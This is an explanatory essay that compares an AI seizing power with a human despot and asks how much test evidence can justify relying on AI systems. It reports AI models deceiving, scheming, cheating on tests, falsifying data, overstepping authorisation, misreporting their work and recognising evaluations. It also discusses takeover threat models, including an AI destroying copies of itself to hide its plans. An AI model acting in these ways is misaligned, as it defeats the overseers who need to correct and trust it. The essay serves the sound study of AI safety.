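An AI's written reasoning can give people a kind of evidence that they don't have about a despot. The table lists four other advantages and what would probably happen to them if the AI took power.

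| Advantage over a despot | While people control the AI | After the AI takes power |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectable internals | Developers can record and alter any part of its computation | Lost, unless the AI allows inspection |
| Repeatable tests on copies | Researchers can repeat one situation thousands of times | Survives if people keep a copy, but weakens as the ruling version changes |
| Training records | Developers can search them for influences on its goals | Survives if people keep the records, but they don't cover what the AI learns in power |
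| No evolved need for revenge or status | Observers can give less weight to some human motives | Probably survives, since taking power would not create the need |

If people had kept a copy of the AI out of its reach, researchers could put the copy into simulations of the ruling AI's situation to help predict what it would do. The copy's choices would be an imperfect guide, because the ruling AI would have learned things that the copy had not, and the copy might recognise that it was in a simulation. If the ruling AI wanted to keep its plans secret, it would have a reason to find and destroy any copies.

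An AI could still punish people even though it has no evolved need for revenge. A model trained on many stories about revenge could learn to play a vengeful character. An AI could also punish people to deter others, without wanting them to suffer.

Most of these advantages therefore depend on people controlling the AI, so people would lose them when predictions mattered most. Even before then, the advantages are imperfect, since auditors often miss objectives that researchers have planted in a model. A despot also becomes harder to predict as he gains power, but he still has a human body and a human past that help people predict him.

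### One AI or many

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training has a 5% chance of giving an AI a harmful goal. If 100 AIs are trained independently, there is about a 97% chance that between one and nine will have harmful goals. If the 100 are copies of one AI, there is a 95% chance that none has a harmful goal and a 5% chance that they all do. The expected number is five in both cases, but it is a useful forecast only when the AIs are independent.

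Copies of an AI don't always act alike. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident never joined the attack, although the same model powered most of them. But copies share what they learned in training. If one copy has learned a mistaken idea of what people want, the others probably have too, and asking a second copy to check the first may only repeat the error.

A single AI also has no colleagues who might disagree with it. In October 1964 the other Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev from office, and *Pravda* soon published an attack on "hare-brained scheming". Their dissent ended some of his policies and showed outsiders some of what the leadership had been arguing about. Copies of the AI that shared a goal would have little reason to resist one another or complain in public.

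If there were many AIs with different developers and goals, some could report on others, and each would have to consider how the rest might react. People could also compare them and learn which kinds of training lead to which kinds of behaviour. But any one AI's next action might be harder to predict, because it would depend on what the others did. The AIs might also work together against people, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

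Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences grow more alike as the models get larger, so a hundred AIs from different companies might share many of the same errors. Even if they were fully independent, and each had an invented 5% chance of having a harmful goal, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of them did. Whether that is worse than a 5% chance of a harmful single ruler depends on whether the other AIs could stop the harmful ones.

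### Better on average but less certain

A ruler who is hard to predict isn't necessarily a bad one. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) asks whether it would be worse for a human to take over the world with AI's help or for an AI to do so. The research organisation Forethought published this revised version of his forum post as a rough note and warned readers that it had limited confidence in the conclusions.

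Davidson expects AIs to live up to human moral standards better than people do, on average. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from behaving badly when they can get away with it. Developers reward AIs for appearing kind and helpful, and can monitor their behaviour and even their thinking more closely than any society can monitor its members. Davidson grants that developers may increasingly reward very capable AIs for tricking them, but he still thinks AIs will get far more reward for good behaviour than people ever have.

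He is much less certain about AIs' values than about people's. Most people like happiness, love, games and friendship, even if some also want awful things, but an AI might care about something that seems senseless to us. This uncertainty matters because the relevant comparison is between the humans and the AIs that would seize power, and seizing power is evidence of bad values.

Davidson illustrates the point with a graph but gives no numbers, so the example here uses invented ones. Suppose that each agent has a score for how good its values are, that the scores of humans and of AIs each follow a bell curve, and that only agents scoring below −2 seize power.

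| Invented example | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
| Share with a score below −2 | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| Average score of those below −2 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

The last row comes from a standard formula. If *μ* is the average, *σ* the standard deviation and *t* the threshold, the average score below the threshold is

*μ* − *σ* × φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*t* − *μ*)/*σ*.

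Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. AIs have better values than humans on average, but AIs that seize power have worse values on average than humans who do.

The wide curve for AIs can represent large differences among them or people's ignorance of what they will be like. Research could reduce that ignorance.

### Why Davidson doubts the threshold

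Davidson adds that a threshold for bad values does not quite capture who takes power, because an agent with excellent long-term goals could want power to achieve them. The main thing holding it back would be a commitment to cooperate and to respect the law, property and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept human correction and control. It would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values, because corrigibility may be difficult to achieve for separate reasons.

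A change to the invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 2.3% of humans and 10.6% of AIs still seize power, but that they are the agents with the least restraint, not the ones with the worst values. Let *r* be the correlation between restraint and good values, and assume that restraint also follows a bell curve. The average scores of those who seize power are then

−2.37*r* for humans and 0.5 − 3.46*r* for AIs.

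If *r* is 1, the results are the same as before. If *r* is 0.3, they are about −0.7 for humans and −0.5 for AIs, so the AI would be the better ruler. The two results are equal when *r* is about 0.46. Nobody has measured this correlation, and it may differ between humans and AIs.

Davidson also doubts that AIs will have alien values. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and AIs both learn, so an AI's goals should be recognisable to people and broadly good. He accepts that an AI's values could change as it learned more, but points out that the values of humans in power could change in the same way. People a thousand years ago, for example, might have said that only God was good, and few of their descendants would put it that way.

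The humans who would seize power might be especially bad. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Some might be sadistic or want revenge, whereas an AI with alien values would have neither motive to make people suffer. But he notes that people with these traits often behave badly because it gets them something. A ruler with complete security and plenty of everything would have less to gain from mistreating people.

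Davidson gives considerable weight to competence. An AI capable of seizing the world would have to be extremely intelligent, and he expects it to avoid very damaging mistakes, such as mishandling threats. Despots make serious mistakes even when they mean no harm. In 1959 the party chief of the Ryazan region promised Khrushchev that the region would triple its meat deliveries within a year. Farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock to meet the target, and production collapsed the following year. Davidson accepts that a human who followed an AI's advice could avoid mistakes as well as an AI could.

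His main reservation is that he is extrapolating from today's AIs. Developers may train future ones mostly on automated tasks, such as programming, which reward steady progress and efficient use of resources but not kindness. An AI with those drives might use much of the future for things that people consider worthless. He thinks it would still create a lot of value because it would also have had some training in kindness.

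Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He was a little bolder in his original post, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, where he ended by leaning towards "preferring AI even conditional on takeover".

### The case for a human ruler

Several critics of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought Davidson was too optimistic about AIs' average values. Evan Hubinger argued that the post was right only if it is easy to give AIs good values. He thought it would be easy enough if developers mostly trained models to predict text and added a little training on human preferences, but he expected them to use much more reinforcement learning that rewards results. If good values are hard to instil, he said, an AI takeover would be both more likely and worse. The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues gives his worry some support,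 since a model that learned to cheat on automated coding tasks also began to sabotage other work.

Another critic objected that any very capable AI would behave in training as Carlsmith's schemers do, so its good behaviour would reveal almost nothing about its goals. This critic thought the AI's goals would almost certainly be bad from the start, so a takeover would add hardly any evidence about them. On that view, the average score of 0.5 for AIs in the invented example is far too high.

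The critics also disagreed about whether people would recognise an AI's goals. One cited systems that learned goals their developers had not intended, such as a network that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify the rulers in the images. Someone replied that rulers are familiar, so this shows only that AIs may not want what people tell them to want. The critic accepted the objection and said that the idea that more complex systems would have less recognisable goals was only an intuition.

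The same critic argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human despot to cause human extinction. Almost no competent human wants everyone dead, whereas many of the goals an AI might have would lead to extinction even if the AI didn't seek it for its own sake. Another commenter answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and if he could have replaced anyone with a machine, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The critic replied that most human desires beyond physical needs concern other people, even if the desire is to see them cower, and that a terrible ruler would leave some chance of a better future, whereas extinction is permanent.

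A participant in another forum discussion, *A question I was thinking about the other evening*, expects an AI in power to kill everyone for one reason or another, but thinks the future would probably be nice if it didn't. To this participant, powerful humans seem less likely to kill everyone and more likely to live in luxury while others suffer. Much as in Davidson's two curves, the AI's possible outcomes are extreme and the human's fall in a narrower range.

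The participant also observes that people in even the worst societies can in theory rise up together, and that they might lose this option under superhuman AI no matter who controls it. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, would object to either kind of ruler, because they hold that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does so. This view supports self-government but gives no reason to prefer a despot to an AI.

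Davidson's conclusion is reasonable if training usually gives AIs decent values and, when it fails, mainly fails to give them restraint. His critics are right if good behaviour usually hides goals that have little to do with human welfare. They disagree about how much people can learn from an AI's behaviour before it has power, and experience of rule by either kind of agent can't settle this in advance.

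### Predictably cruel, unpredictably kind

A ruler can be easy to predict and still be terrible. In July 1937 the Soviet secret police issued Order No. 00447, which gave each region quotas of people to shoot and to send to camps. Anyone who read it could have confidently predicted mass killing. An AI with unpredictable plans, by contrast, might cure diseases by methods nobody had thought of.

Predictability helps people even under a cruel ruler, because those who know what the ruler punishes can sometimes avoid doing it, hide or leave the country. People under a kind but unpredictable AI would find it hard to plan their lives, and its past kindness would be limited evidence that it would stay kind.

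Someone choosing between the two rulers would have to decide how much risk to accept to avoid a bad but certain outcome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that life under a despot is certain to be worth −2, while life under an AI has a 70% chance of being worth 3 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. The average for the AI is −0.9, so someone who cared only about averages would choose the AI, but someone who wanted above all to avoid the worst outcome would choose the despot. If −10 stands for extinction, many people would choose the despot even if the chance of extinction were much lower than 30%.

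## How much trust is justified when an AI's goals are only partly known?

People already have to decide whether to let an AI read their email, change their software or spend their money. They make these decisions without fully knowing the AI's goals, just as an employer hires a bookkeeper without fully knowing the bookkeeper's. How much they need to know depends on whether they want to trust the AI or only rely on it.

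### Relying and trusting

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. On her account, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on his habits, which were so regular that he served as a clock. Baier says that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. People can even rely on someone who bears them no goodwill, as when a blackmail victim relies on the blackmailer to keep a secret as long as the payments arrive.

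Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that they can only rely on it, because an AI feels nothing for the people who depend on it and nobody can hold it responsible. C. Thi Nguyen understands trust more broadly, as relying on something without stopping to ask whether it will let you down, so a climber can trust a rope.

Neither account fits an AI agent well, and reliance on an agent is easier to justify than either kind of trust. Unlike a rope, an agent may have goals that concern its users, but Baier's kind of trust would require good evidence that those goals include goodwill. Nguyen's kind requires no such evidence, but it is risky because people who have stopped asking whether an AI is reliable won't notice when it no longer is.

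### Enough knowledge for the job

People often rely on things they don't understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane worked it out in 1971. Doctors meanwhile had good evidence of what it did at ordinary doses in ordinary patients, but that evidence didn't cover everyone. In the early 1980s, researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections.

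Evidence about how an AI behaves with particular tasks, tools and permissions can justify limited reliance on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in realistic office software, designed to tempt models into mistakes such as unauthorised purchases and leaks of private data. GPT-5.6 Sol had a misaligned outcome 18.8% of the time. When OpenAI gave it rules about when to stop and ask the user, the rate fell to 8.0%. An employer could use that result without knowing Sol's goals. The newer model, Astra, had a rate of 3.4% without the rules and 3.0% with them, but its rate of leaking data didn't improve, so an employer worried about leaks would need another safeguard.

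### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Even a perfect test record leaves room for many failures. Suppose that an AI fails at a rate *p* and that each trial is independent of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

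(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If people then used the AI a billion times, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 300,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion trials without a failure.

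Small tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, a company that tests AIs for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. When the instructions explained the harm false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. This is reassuring, but the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 150,000 in a billion uses.

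### What the bound takes for granted

The calculation works only if the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the AI. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym and planted an extra copy of the flag in a system the models had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

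The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested much the same thing in a different way. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out such attacks. The two tests therefore gave different results about which model was safer.

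Trials also have to be independent. If testers run each of 100 scenarios 100 times, they have 10,000 results. But if the AI always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have only 100 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 3%.

Copies of one AI pose another problem after testing, because they can all fail for the same reason. Three hundred thousand failures scattered over a year would mostly be separate accidents that people could deal with one at a time, but the same number in one hour, after every copy misunderstood a news event, could be a disaster. Both cases could satisfy the same bound on the average failure rate.

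### Models that recognise a test

Testers also assume that an AI will behave in real use as it did in the test, which is doubtful if the AI can tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

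These scores measure what models can recognise when asked. Other measurements are based on signs that a model has recognised a test unprompted. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures, and the others come from OpenAI's system card.

| What the testers counted | Newer model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests: reasoning that mentions being in a test | GPT-6 Astra, 41.1% | GPT-5.5, 27.7% |
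| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks: reasoning that shows awareness of a test | GPT-6 Astra, 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.8% |
| Anthropic's audits: internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% | Claude Mythos 5.1, 35% |

Each row measures something different, so the two models can be compared only within a row. At its highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being in a test in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

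Recognising a test can make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment where Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

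Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI researchers compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar cases of real use. The test measured whether models respect warnings. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, probably because they misjudged the test's purpose. Models that guessed the purpose correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they should be resisting malicious instructions. The latter may have taken the warnings for an attack. The researchers note that they could match tests to real cases only roughly.

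Testers therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that a model always behaves somewhat worse in real use. They have to measure the effect for each model, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour when it suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representation of being in a test, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. OpenAI tried a simpler check on its simulated coding tasks, excluding every task where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check is incomplete, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

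Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 trials without a failure, only 100 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in such situations is therefore about 3%, a hundred times higher than if all 10,000 trials counted.

### The first grant of great power

Great power is the hardest condition to reproduce in a test. Testers can simulate it, but the AI may recognise the simulation. They can't safely give an AI real control of a country as an experiment, because an AI that failed might be able to stop them from taking that control back. Bellot and colleagues also proved that there are limits to what an AI's behaviour elsewhere can show about circumstances it has never met.

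People can still extend an AI's power gradually. A shop might let an AI approve refunds of up to $20, then $200, and check its decisions at each stage. If the AI abuses its position, the shop loses some money and reduces the limit. Elections and courts similarly keep human leaders' power reversible. But at some point the AI might gain enough power to resist correction, and its record up to then would come entirely from a time when people could still correct it. Researchers sometimes call the first time an AI has that much power the "first critical try".

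The size of the possible loss also affects how much evidence people need. Let *B* be the benefit if the AI behaves well, *L* the loss if it doesn't, and *p* the probability that it doesn't. Giving it the power is worthwhile on average only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the loss is nine times the benefit, a risk of up to 10% is acceptable. If it is a million times the benefit, the risk has to be below about one in a million. Showing that by testing alone would take about three million independent trials without a failure, and nobody can reproduce the conditions those trials would need.

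An irreversible error also prevents people from learning. A shop that discovers a bad refund can find the cause and fix it before the next one, but after a permanent loss of control, people could not fix the AI and try again. Evidence that would be ample for letting an AI approve refunds may therefore be far too weak for giving the same AI control of an army.

### Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

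John Zerilli and three colleagues point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people regularly give power to others whose minds they can't inspect. They argue that human decisions are often opaque too, and that some proposed rules for AI set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful. When people justify an action, they normally cite beliefs and desires, as in Dennett's intentional stance. A judge explaining a sentence, for example, gives her reasons and doesn't describe her neurons. Zerilli and his colleagues think explanations of an algorithm's decisions should usually take a similar form and leave out its internal workings.

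Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), arguing that some situations, including some in automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. If a driverless car hits a cyclist because it misclassified her as a plastic bag, that explanation may be enough for an inquiry into what happened. But engineers also have to find out which part of the system caused the error, since thousands of other cars may be running the same software.

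Zerilli and colleagues are right that nobody should reject an AI merely because it is opaque if the alternative is a person who is just as opaque and makes more mistakes. But people can apply the same standard to both and still ask for more evidence about the AI. If they always ask for evidence in proportion to the possible harm and to how little they already know, they will ask for more evidence about an AI with thousands of identical copies and no human history than about one new judge. For the same reason, they should ask for more evidence about a dictator than about a judge.

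### Honesty and "schmonesty"

Yudkowsky and Soares think testing can't justify giving great power to an AI built by present methods, because they expect it to have strange drives. Carlsmith replies in a 2025 essay that an AI's motivations can be safe without being human-like. He uses "human-like" to mean structured by human concepts, so an AI that wanted paperclips as humans understand them would count as human-like.

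Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals could create a worthless future if it pursued them as hard as possible and accepted no correction. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, and that they don't need one that would be safe under those conditions. Its refusal would work like a rule about its own actions. An agent with such a rule against lying won't lie now, even if it expects that telling the truth will lead it to tell five lies later.

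Rules like this may tolerate small errors better than long-term goals do. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training and testing. The two concepts would lead to different behaviour in some possible situations, but the second AI is dangerous only if it actually meets one of those situations and then does something catastrophic.

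Carlsmith thinks that refusing to seize power is more like recognising cats than like creating the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would make, which suggests that their concept of a cat differs from ours, but they are still reliable enough to be useful on new photographs. A system trying to create the most cat-like image would need a more accurate concept, because it would be searching for extreme cases.

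He also sees several ways this could fail. An AI that refuses to lie might find a way to take power without lying, or give its rule too little weight when the stakes are high. Its good behavior in training might also have been a deception, a danger his comparison doesn't address because image classifiers don't scheme. Strange concepts make these failures harder to predict. Carlsmith thinks depending on superintelligent AIs with alien drives is extremely dangerous, and wants less powerful AIs to help people find a better method first. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, and says in it that he speaks only for himself.

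Carlsmith's reply shows that strange motivations wouldn't guarantee a disaster. People could rely on an AI without knowing all its goals if they had strong evidence that it would refuse power whenever it had the chance to take it. But an error rate of one in a thousand, which is acceptable in a classifier that labels cats, is too high for an AI with opportunities to seize power. Carlsmith agrees that the standard has to be much higher than for a classifier, and nobody has shown how to meet it.

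### Safety cases and outside evaluators

Developers and governments have to act before these questions are settled. One method, taken from older industries, is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require one from the operator of each offshore installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988.

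OpenAI now uses safety cases too. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout a model's training and accepts that this will slow its releases. A safety case states its assumptions, so critics can look for the weakest one, but its conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions. A case for training a powerful model might assume, for example, that the model can't reach the internet. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access through a fault in the network's settings. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

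Outside evaluators can test assumptions that a developer has overlooked or has an interest in leaving untested. They can also find what the developer's own tests miss, as the UK institute did with Astra. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules about disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Outside evaluators still depend on the access and time they get. For example, Apollo had three days with Astra but could read its reasoning on only two of them.

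Independence doesn't make a test more representative either. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan, a company that says it pays for its own public assessments, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited scoring flaws in only 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model compared. But that rate came from 25 scenarios, and the model might behave differently in others.

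### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and misreported what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

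OpenAI didn't need to know the model's goals to make this decision. The model might have wanted to finish its tasks by any means, or it might have misunderstood what users allowed. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up on difficult work, and that OpenAI still had to investigate what went wrong. Whatever the cause, a model that oversteps its authority in tests can't be relied on to stay within it.

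A few clear violations are enough to show that a model doesn't always stay within its authorised scope, but no number of clean test runs can show that it always will. The decision therefore shows that testing can stop a release. It is much weaker evidence that the models OpenAI does release are safe.

OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). When a developer keeps revising a model until it passes its tests, the final version may have passed only by luck. Suppose a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing a set of tests. If a developer tries five faulty versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. Developers can reduce this risk by using some tests only once and keeping them secret from the people who train the model.
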